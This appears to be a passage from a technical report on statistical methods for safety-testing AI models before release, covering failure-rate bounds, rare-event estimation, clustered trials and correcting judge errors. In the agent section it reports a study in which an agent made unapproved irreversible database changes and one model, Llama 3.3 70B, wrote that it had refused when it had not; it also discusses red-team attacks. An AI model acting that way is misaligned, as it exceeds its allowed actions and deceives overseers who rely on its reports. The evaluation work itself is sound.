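For M, the two rates could be 1% and 0.5%. After 299 clean trials the ratio is 0.22, so this result is about 4.5 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. Assuming that one of the two rates is true and that both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the 1% rate is now 18%. The exact upper bound from the same data is just under 1%, so M passes. The 18% describes what to believe after the result, unlike the 5% in M's gate.

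The two measures can seem to disagree. If M has 5 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 1.05% and M does not pass. Yet that result is nearly five times as probable if the true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it favours the lower rate. M's authority has decided that this much evidence is not enough for a pass.

Kaur bases the amount of evidence an authority should demand on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the authority considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe, a test with no failures must shift those odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% this way takes 915 trials, and each time both rates are divided by ten, the test needs about ten times as many. The reasoning is sound, but an authority would have to defend its starting odds, and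 M's gate doesn't require any.

### Where clean sheets stop being useful

As harm becomes rarer, a test of a given size with no harmful responses is weaker evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe models would both probably produce that result. With 520 prompts, a model with a 0.1% harm rate is 0.77 times as likely to give no harmful responses as a model with a 0.05% rate. That is close to a ratio of 1, which would mean the result provides no evidence.

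Kaur uses this to derive a boundary. Suppose that no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and that a useful result must at least double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate. Then a test with no failures is useful only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Below that, she argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, since those rates are largely unknown.

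The boundary is only as reliable as its assumptions, and the doubling standard is lenient. A model that fails once in 72,000 requests on average would complete 100,000 trials without a failure about a quarter of the time. Under the 5% standard of M's gate, 100,000 trials without a failure can support a limit no lower than about one in 33,000.

She also compares the evidence from a clean run, one with no harmful answers, with the evidence from a single harmful answer. She measures both in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts, the two count equally when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. At lower rates, the single failure counts for more. At 0.01%, for example, it provides 0.96 bits and the clean run 0.04, a ratio of 26 to 1.

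If the elevated failure rate is above 0.13%, a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one, and at 1% Kaur puts the advantage at 1.4 to 1. That ratio compares two results that both suggest the model is safe, because a model failing at 1% should produce about five failures in 520 trials. A single failure in 520 trials counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

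All of this concerns rates. If the question is whether M can ever produce a working recipe for a nerve agent, one confirmed example proves that it can, while any number of trials without one is very weak evidence that it can't.

### Discrimination matters more than attack success

Many safety testers attack the model, adapting each prompt to its last answer, rather than drawing requests at random. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harm. Kaur argues that this is the wrong figure for judging what a failed attack proves. That depends on how likely the attack procedure is to succeed against an unsafe model and how likely it is to succeed against an acceptable one.

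Suppose a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against M, that result is nine times as probable for an acceptable model. A random test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. Suppose another procedure also breaks 90% of unsafe models but 85% of acceptable ones. Five separate failures of this procedure against M would provide slightly less evidence that M is acceptable than one failure of the first. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure any real attack.

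To use this argument, a tester must know both probabilities. Estimating the first requires a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how well their attacks work on them. Estimating the second requires attacks on models already known to be acceptable, which is harder to arrange. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even when an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer.

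Even a highly discriminating attack could not replace M's gate, because the authority set its limit for a population of requests, and an attacker's prompts are not a random sample of that population. An attack can add evidence about what a determined person could get from M, but a failed attack does not show that M's failure rate is below 1%.

### Can any method reach rarer failures?

Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million direct samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Several research groups have looked for methods that need fewer samples. Most of their methods address failures that are rare among repeated answers to one prompt, whereas M's failure rate is an average over many different requests.

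Such failures are common in models that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests led to a harmful answer at least once.

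Angell and colleagues use **importance sampling** to estimate these small probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. In a simplified example, the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, the unsafe version does so once in 10, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times more probable under the unsafe version. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is therefore 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would probably give no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

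In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the unsafe version can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can, because the estimate omits any kind that never appears. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and left out the requests for which direct sampling found no harm. Some of their estimates are below one in a million, and 10,000 samples can barely check rates that low.

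The effect of wording is a bigger problem for a gate. Phi-4's estimated chance of harm was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of M's failure rate, and the tester would still need a large random sample of requests.

Liu and colleagues use splitting, which leaves the model unchanged. They start many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. They copy answers from the groups that seem more likely to end in harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its share of the total probability. The final estimate is the combined weight of the harmful answers. It is correct on average however they form the groups, but poor groups make it very noisy.

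They tested this on a small story-writing model and a toxic outcome with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping based partly on the model's internal activity was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping based only on the text so far, which doesn't require access to the model's internals, was less than half as efficient as direct sampling. Even with the more efficient grouping, the typical spread between runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run was not enough to decide whether the model passed.

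Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a related idea to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They break one rare event into a chain of more common steps, so that six steps with a probability of one in 10 make one in a million. Their method works on the internal activity of models with one to four layers and predicts when a particular word will be the model's top prediction. They warn that methods which search for harmful inputs often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero, which a reader could mistake for safety. They also find that the best method depends on which error is worse. When underestimates are much worse, as they are for M's authority, a method that tends to overestimate can be preferable to a more accurate one.

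In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst test queries. They estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer and take the ten highest. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest probabilities should rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They therefore fit a straight line to these ten on a suitable scale and extend it to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of their misuse cases.

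A tester with black-box access could do this by sampling many answers to each query, but that is expensive. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries when they tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts are also too uncertain for a gate like M's. Across the main tests, the forecasts underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, and a tenfold error is the difference between 0.3% and 3%. Jones and colleagues also assume that later users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which deliberate attackers may not do.

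Importance sampling and the more efficient forms of splitting require access that M's tester lacks. An authority worried about very rare failures could ask the developer to run these methods under supervision, though it would depend on the developer's cooperation. The tester could instead count any partial help as a failure, since it is more common, and show with 2,995 clean trials that it occurs in fewer than 0.1% of answers. To conclude that complete instructions occur in fewer than 0.001%, the authority would also need evidence that at most one partly helpful answer in 100 is complete.

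## What counts as one independent trial?

The calculations so far assume independent trials, in which a failure on one request does not make a failure on the next more likely. A tester who sends 500 requests to M, each 10 times, gets 5,000 outputs but not 5,000 independent trials. If M gives harmful help with a request once, it will probably do so when it receives that request again. Requests written from one template also tend to fail together.

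The exact method still works when M's answers are random, as long as the trials are independent. If the tester draws 5,000 different requests and sends each one once, every trial pairs a random request with a random answer and fails with a probability equal to M's failure rate. The method stops working when several outputs share a source.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household. They measure it with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent trials would give. If the outputs come in groups of *m*, called clusters, then:

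design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of outputs ÷ design effect

Here ρ (rho) is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 when two answers to the same request are no more alike than answers to different requests, and 1 when M always treats a given request the same way.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 for M. Sending 500 requests 10 times each gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 5,000 outputs count as about 909 independent trials (5,000 ÷ 5.5). The confidence interval should be about 2.3 times (√5.5) as wide as one calculated by treating all 5,000 outputs as independent.

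More repeats would hardly help. With 100 outputs per request, the tester would have 50,000 outputs, equivalent to 990 independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which concerns repeated ratings by a language model, gives a general limit of 1/ρ trials per item, however often the tester repeats it. For M, that limit is two trials per request, or 1,000 in total.

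*Who Gets Named* (2026) measured how often language models name individuals in their answers, using 2,400 outputs with 20 per prompt. The within-prompt correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 outputs were worth only 407 independent trials.

### What repeats do to M's gate

The next table compares five ways to run and analyse M's test, assuming that ρ is 0.5 and that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution across requests. The number of failures per request then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

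| Test and analysis | Failures allowed | Chance of a pass at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 requests, once each | 1 | 4.0% | 29% |
| 500 requests, 10 times each, analysed as 5,000 independent trials | 38 | 26% | 87% |
| The same outputs, analysed with the beta-binomial model | 24 | 4.6% | 52% |
| The same outputs, analysed with an effective sample size of 909 | 21 | 2.7% | 42% |
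| 5,000 requests, once each | 38 | 4.7% | over 99% |

A tester who counts repeated outputs for the same request as independent trials has a 26% risk of a false pass, five times what the authority accepted. When analysed properly, the repeats raise a good model's chance of passing from 29% to 52%. Generating the same 5,000 outputs from different requests would raise it to more than 99%.

The tester has to estimate the effect of clustering from the results, usually with the cluster-robust standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions. For each cluster, the tester subtracts the expected number of failures (the overall failure rate times the cluster's size) from the observed number and squares the difference. The tester then adds up the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the total number of outputs to get the standard error.

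Suppose M fails 20 times in 5,000 outputs, a score of 0.4%. If the failures fall on 20 different requests, the cluster-robust standard error is 0.09 percentage points. If M instead fails 10 times out of 10 on each of two requests, the standard error is 0.28 points, because the 20 failures are in effect only two separate ones.

Even the larger standard error is too small for a gate. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the score gives an upper bound of 0.86%, so M would pass. But if M gives the same result each time a request is repeated, the tester has the equivalent of 2 failures in 500 trials, and the exact upper bound is 1.25%. The cluster-robust formula relies on the same normal approximation as the Wald interval, so it has the same weakness when failures are rare.

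### Can an effective sample size go into an exact interval?

Statisticians disagree about the fourth row of the table, where the tester puts 909 into the exact formula as if it were the actual number of trials. Kaur objects that the exact interval applies to a whole number of independent trials, and that an effective sample size is neither whole nor a count of trials. She wants testers to report the exact interval for the nominal count, alongside a second interval from a model that accounts for the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial.

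The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) replaces the number of trials in the exact formula with an effective sample size, which Kaur advises against. Its *Reliability of Estimates* describes this method, the Korn-Graubard interval, which also scales the number of events to match and reduces the effective sample size when there are few clusters. NCHS considers the method reliable for proportions near zero and generally conservative. Kaur is right that the result is no longer exact, but in M's case the error makes the gate stricter, allowing 21 failures where the beta-binomial model allows 24.

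A more serious difficulty is that a good model produces so few failures that ρ is hard to estimate. With no failures, the effective sample size is undefined. For this case, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) tells analysts to use the nominal sample size and flag the estimate for review by a statistician. A gate that copied this rule would treat 5,000 clean outputs from 500 requests as 5,000 trials and report an upper bound of 0.06%. If M's answers to each request were always alike, the correct bound would be 0.6%.

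M's authority can avoid this problem by requiring one output per request. If it allows several outputs per request, it should either fix a cautious value of ρ in the rule before the test or count requests instead of outputs.

However, counting requests changes what the test measures. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal in four cases. Counted as 4 of 328 prompts, the result has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. The rate of prompts with at least one bad response also rises with the number of samples per prompt, so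 it can't be compared with a limit on responses, such as M's.

### Templates and shared sources

Results on different prompts can be as correlated as results on repeats of one prompt. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance with several thousand questions, about 45 for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

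Safety testers build prompt sets in a similar way. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by writing five paraphrases of each original. The paraphrases serve their purpose, which is to show whether a model accepts one wording and rejects another. But in an estimate of the overall refusal rate, if the correlation within each family of six were 0.5, the 10,000 prompts would give only as much information as about 2,900 independent prompts.

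Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by drawing the same number of problems from fewer and fewer sources. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so by the formula above, those 100 problems gave as much information as about 13 independent ones.

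The ordinary formula gave 95% intervals of about the same width in both designs, so a tester using it would not have noticed that the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised that share to only 85%, because 10 templates contain little information about how much templates differ. Qiu got it close to 95% by estimating ρ from other questions beforehand and widening the intervals accordingly.

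Shared sources do not always matter this much. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the project explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Group size alone doesn't show how much clustering matters, so evaluators also have to measure how similar the results are within each group.

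Qiu also warns that a high ρ does not prove that shared sources are to blame. On another mathematics benchmark, grouping problems by subject and difficulty gave a ρ of 0.40, but the extra variation disappeared when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. A tester could do the same for M by drawing a fixed number of requests on each subject.

### Fixed prompts or the population behind them

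The effective sample size of 909 applies to M's failure rate across the whole population of requests. If the authority cared only about the 500 requests in the test, the differences between them would add no uncertainty, because the tester has sent every one. The only uncertainty would come from chance in M's answers, and enough repeats could bring it as close to zero as the tester wanted.

At a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.10 percentage points for the 500 fixed requests and about 0.33 points for the population. Treating the outputs as 5,000 independent trials gives 0.14 points, which is too large for the fixed requests and much too small for the population.

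In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, the fixed target, suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version does better than the old one on the same questions. M's limit applies to a population, so its gate needs generalized accuracy.

The statistical model that NIST suggests for the second target is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version for M, every request has its own failure probability:

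log-odds of failure on a request = overall level + that request's own deviation

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of failure and the chance of success. The model assumes that the deviations follow a normal distribution, and the tester estimates the overall level and the spread of the deviations using all the outputs at once. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that engineers who test military equipment use such models to account for day-to-day changes in performance and draw conclusions that extend beyond the days they observed.

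NIST tried this on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, averaging one result per question gave valid but wide intervals, averaging several trials per question narrowed them, and the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide.

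The GLMM also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models tested averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but the questions differed more from each other. A tester would therefore gain more from adding new questions on the table task, and relatively more from repeating questions on the fallacies task. NIST also found that the expert difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so an authority should not assume that experts can predict which requests M is likely to fail on.

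None of these benchmarks measures rare harmful behaviour, for which a GLMM is riskier. Suppose that M fails on a typical request 0.1% of the time and that the log-odds of failure vary between requests with a standard deviation of 2. M's average failure rate is then about 0.6%, because a small number of requests cause most of the failures. A verdict from a GLMM therefore depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, which a test with a handful of failures can hardly check. M's authority could use a GLMM to plan its test or to find weak spots, but should base the verdict on the exact method, applied to separate requests.

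### Wording, random seeds and temperature

The wording of a request in M's population can determine whether a model refuses it. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked language models to recommend local services in several paraphrases. The models never refused a paraphrase that asked for a list. When the subject was doctors or nursing homes, they refused paraphrases that asked for advice or for someone trustworthy 64% to 84% of the time. These requests were harmless, but a test that used a single wording could have reported a refusal rate of zero or of more than half.

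*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests, comparing a standard wording of each request with rewordings that kept its meaning. Testing only the standard wording missed new unsafe compliance of 5% to 13%. No type of rewording was always the most dangerous, so a tester couldn't fix the problem by replacing the standard wording with a single type of rewording. The paper recommends testing about three wordings of each request.

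That advice is good for finding failures, but the tester has to be careful when using the results in a gate. If the tester counts a request as failed when any of three wordings produces harmful help, the failure rate will be higher than the one M's limit refers to. If the tester counts all three answers separately, they form a cluster. For M's gate, the tester should randomly draw both the request and its wording, with the wordings in proportions the authority has specified in its definition of the population.

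Settings also affect the result. The most important is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The seed is a number that starts the random process, so different seeds usually give different answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using four temperatures with five seeds each, which produced 70,080 responses. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

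Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. On average, labels varied between seeds for 7.8% of prompts at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Even at 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness, one of the models gave identical text for all five seeds on only 17.6% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations. Some of the label changes were mistakes by the grading model, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

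The 18–28% range probably overstates the problem for a pass/fail test. Many changes were between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen merged partial help with refusals, the average fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Even so, the result rules out treating one answer as the model's settled response to a prompt.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because a single response from one of the models matched the majority label from all 20 settings only 92.5% of the time. This rule does not suit M's gate, because a majority vote would count a request as safe even if M gave harmful help on 4 of 10 attempts, and four in ten users who sent it would get that help. One response per request is enough to estimate an average failure rate, since lucky and unlucky draws balance out over many requests. The tester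 needs to use the temperature that users get and record it, because a failure rate measured at temperature 0 may not apply at temperature 1.

### Agents that cause damage only sometimes

AI agents take actions as well as write answers, so setting up a task for one can require far more work than writing a prompt. Khurdi's August 2026 study therefore used only 20 tasks and repeated each one, usually 8 or 16 times per model, for a total of 2,128 runs across nine models. After each run, a program compared the simulated company database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. In the main task, for example, the agent was supposed to stop before making a change that a review board had not approved.

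No model caused damage on every run of any task. The highest rate among the models held back for the final test was 12 damaging runs out of 16. Among the four models used to develop the study, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once, but on average 80% of a pair's runs were clean. An auditor who ran each task once would therefore have missed most of these pairs.

The evidence from the three held-out models is weaker. A single clean run missed the damage 57.5% of the time, but this rate comes from only 5 pairs. Khurdi had set a minimum of 8 before the test, so he reports the rate as underpowered and does not claim that it confirms the first result. Weighting each pair by its number of damaging runs would lower the rate to 49.4%.

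Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so the 80% does not describe the tasks an agent would meet at work. He also found that no task always fails. On the held-out models, none of the 5 damaging pairs always failed, but with so few pairs, the 95% upper bound on the share that always fail is 45%.

In 12 of 16 runs, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the unapproved change but wrote that it had refused. A grader who read only its messages would have marked all 12 as safe. Khurdi had expected many models to do this, but two held-out models mostly caused the same damage openly, so he dropped the general claim, as the criteria he had set in advance required.

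Repeated runs were needed to discover that the damage was intermittent, but they cannot make up for having only 20 tasks. Across the held-out models and two more advanced ones, Khurdi estimated a correlation of 0.212 between runs of the same model on the same task. If that value held for one model, unlimited runs of 20 tasks would be worth at most about 94 independent trials. Showing that the damage rate across a wider population of tasks is below 1% takes 299 independent trials with no damage, so 94 would not be enough.

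### Dividing a budget between new prompts and repeats

The best division depends on ρ and on what each part of the test costs. If a new request costs *a* to write and check, and each output costs *b* to generate and grade, the number of outputs per request that gives the largest effective sample size is:

m = √[(a ÷ b) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

The tester rounds this to a whole number of at least 1. Suppose M's tester has 200 hours, grading an output takes two minutes, and ρ is 0.5. The table gives the effective sample size if the requests are already written and if each one takes 18 minutes to write.

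| Outputs per request | Requests already written | New requests take 18 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 10 | 1,091 | 573 |

M's authority has already described a large population of requests, so drawing another request costs almost nothing, and the tester should send each one only once. If a request instead cost nine times as much as an output, three outputs per request would be best. At those same costs, the formula would give nine outputs per request if ρ were 0.1 and one if ρ were 0.9.

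The tester can estimate ρ from earlier tests of similar models. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that the results of 10 earlier systems, or even 3, predicted the effect of clustering for a typical new one, although individual systems varied. A small pilot on M itself would produce too few failures to estimate ρ well. Without good earlier data, the tester should assume a high ρ and send each request once. If requests are expensive enough to justify repeats, the tester should still use at least 299 separately drawn requests for a 1% limit, since in the worst case the repeats add no information.

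## What if the grader makes mistakes?

Grading 10,000 answers at two minutes each would take a person more than 300 hours, so testers often use a judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs as acceptable or not. The exact method assumes that every label is correct. If the judge makes mistakes, the upper bound applies to the rate at which the judge flags answers, which can be far from the rate at which the tested model fails.

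Two numbers describe these mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Together they determine what the tester sees:

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

Suppose an authority sets a limit of 5% and uses a judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.005. If a model fails 7% of the time, the judge flags about 4.7% of its answers (0.005 + 0.595 × 0.07), so a rule based on the score passes the model. Using an upper bound doesn't solve the problem. The exact method passes this model about 45% of the time with 10,000 answers and about 97% of the time with 50,000, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the flagged rate of 4.7% rather than the true failure rate of 7%.

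At M's limit of 1%, false positives matter more. A judge with an FPR of 2% flags 2% of M's answers even if M never gives harmful help, so M's measured rate would be twice the limit.

If the tester knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The tester has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that accounts for random error in both the test and the calibration set. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its raw labels almost never contained the true rate, while the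 corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Moving the cut-off instead of the score

Feng and colleagues build the same correction into a pass/fail test. They leave the judge's score alone and change the number it has to beat:

1. People label a small sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same ones. The tester estimates the TPR from the failures and the FPR from the acceptable outputs.
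2. The tester converts the limit into a flagged rate: shifted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit.
3. The tester subtracts a margin for chance: cut-off = shifted limit − 1.645 × √(A + B + C).
4. The judge labels a large, separate sample. The model passes if the flagged share is below the cut-off.

The three terms under the square root are variances, one for each source of uncertainty:

- A = shifted limit × (1 − shifted limit) ÷ number of judged outputs
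- B = limit² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of failures in the calibration set
- C = (1 − limit)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ number of acceptable outputs in the calibration set

For example, suppose the limit is 5% and the calibration set has 50 failures and 450 acceptable outputs. The judge flags 45 of the failures, a TPR of 0.90, and 9 of the acceptable outputs, an FPR of 0.02. It then labels 10,000 more outputs. The shifted limit is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 6.4%. The margin is 1.16 percentage points, so the cut-off is a flagged rate of 5.24%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.7%.

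Uncertainty about the FPR accounts for 79% of the variance, even though the tester estimated it from nine times as many outputs as the TPR. Nearly all the judged outputs are acceptable, so a small error in the FPR applies to nearly all of them. The table shows what the tester would gain from more data of each kind.

| Change | Cut-off (flagged rate) | Equivalent true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.24% | 3.68% |
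| 100,000 judged outputs instead of 10,000 | 5.30% | 3.75% |
| 100 calibration failures instead of 50 | 5.27% | 3.71% |
| 900 acceptable calibration outputs instead of 450 | 5.50% | 3.97% |
| Error rates known exactly | 6.00% | 4.54% |

Adding 450 human labels helps more than having the grader judge ten times as many outputs. Lee and colleagues give a formula that uses a small pilot to divide a labelling budget between failures and acceptable outputs.

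The last row shows what Feng and colleagues call the oracle gap, the statistical power lost because the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates. A model with a true failure rate of 3.5% would almost always pass if the tester knew those error rates, but it passes only about 59% of the time when they are estimated from this calibration set. They suggest narrowing the gap by assuming a range for each error rate, for example that the judge catches at least 80% of failures. If the assumption is wrong, the test may pass too many bad models.

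### How strong is the guarantee?

Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the procedure controls false passes in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. Under the theorem, the risk of a false pass is at most 5% plus a remainder of unknown size, which shrinks with the square root of each sample size. With 50 calibration failures, one part of the remainder is 0.14 multiplied by an unknown constant. An authority therefore cannot use the theorem to show that its risk is below 5%, or even 10%.

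The procedure does well in the example above, where a direct calculation shows that a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the 5% limit would pass about 3% of the time. It does badly when the calibration set contains few failures. Suppose a judge never flags acceptable answers but catches only 80% of harmful ones, and the tester has 10 failures to calibrate it with. The judge catches all 10 about 11% of the time. When that happens, the tester estimates a TPR of 1 with no uncertainty, since TPR × (1 − TPR) is zero, and almost always passes a model at the limit. The overall risk of a false pass is about 12%.

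This is the weakness of the Wald interval again. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may fail when calibration sets are tiny or failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds as a future improvement. Lee and colleagues partly fix the problem by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration count. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, which would usually prevent the false pass in this example.

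In one of Feng and colleagues' runs, a small calibration set led the test to pass a model that was over the limit. The model, a small language model, classified tweets as hate speech or not, and its true error rate was 41% against a limit of 30%. On the 25 calibration tweets, the judge caught all 8 of the model's mistakes but also flagged 9 of its 17 correct answers, which gave an estimated FPR of 53% and a shifted limit of 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the larger sample, so the model passed. The tester should have seen that 17 labels were too few, because a flagged rate below the estimated FPR implies a negative failure rate. A test that used only the 25 human labels correctly withheld a pass.

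### When is a judge better than human labels alone?

People have to label the calibration set anyway, so the tester could simply count the failures in it and ignore the judge. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which the judge gives more power than this. With *L* for the limit and *r* for the model's true failure rate, it is:

(TPR − FPR)² > [L² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ r + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ [r(1 − r)]

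The condition assumes a large random calibration set and a practically unlimited number of judged outputs. It gets harder to meet as failures get rarer, because the right-hand side is divided by *r*.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In two datasets of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, a failure was a comment that a small model misclassified. In a third dataset, SafeRLHF, it was an unsafe answer from the model Alpaca-7B. They repeated each test 1,000 times with the allowed risk of a false pass set at 5%, and false passes stayed within that limit. The judge added power only when its TPR was high and its FPR low. In a simulation with a limit of 25% and a TPR of 95%, the judge clearly outperformed 100 human labels when its FPR was 5%, but did no better, or did worse, when its FPR was 50%.

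Those failure rates are far above M's. If M's true failure rate is 0.5% and the judge catches 90% of failures, the condition requires an FPR below about 0.22%. A direct calculation with a calibration set of 1,941 outputs gives a looser threshold, near 0.5%. The judge in the worked example has an FPR of 2%. With that judge and its 500 calibration labels, M would pass only if no more than about 1.8% of its outputs were flagged, so even a version of M that never failed would probably not pass.

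More calibration would fix this, but the tester would need about 6,500 human-labelled acceptable answers to estimate the FPR precisely enough to pass a model at 0.5% about 80% of the time, however many outputs the judge labelled. The plan with 1,941 trials and a cut-off of 12 has the same power and needs people to label only 1,941 answers, so using this judge for M would increase the amount of human labelling.

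Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for tests with more evenly divided results. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge that makes both kinds of mistake equally often must be at least 85% accurate to be useful, whatever the failure rate, and about 99% accurate when the failure rate is 1%.

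### Prediction-powered inference

A rival method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't estimate the TPR or FPR at all. The tester takes the judge's flagged rate on the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounted on the calibration set. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human failure rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the calibration set)

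PPI++ gives the judge's grades the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a poor judge has little influence. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge.

Suppose people label 500 randomly drawn outputs and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of those failures and 10 of the 480 acceptable outputs. It then flags 5.5% of another 10,000 outputs. If the limit is 5%, whether the model passes depends on the method used.

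| Method | Estimated failure rate | Comparison | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, exact method | 4.0% | upper bound 5.8% | no |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.9% | 5.50% flagged, cut-off 5.25% | no |
| PPI | 3.9% | upper bound 5.09% | no |
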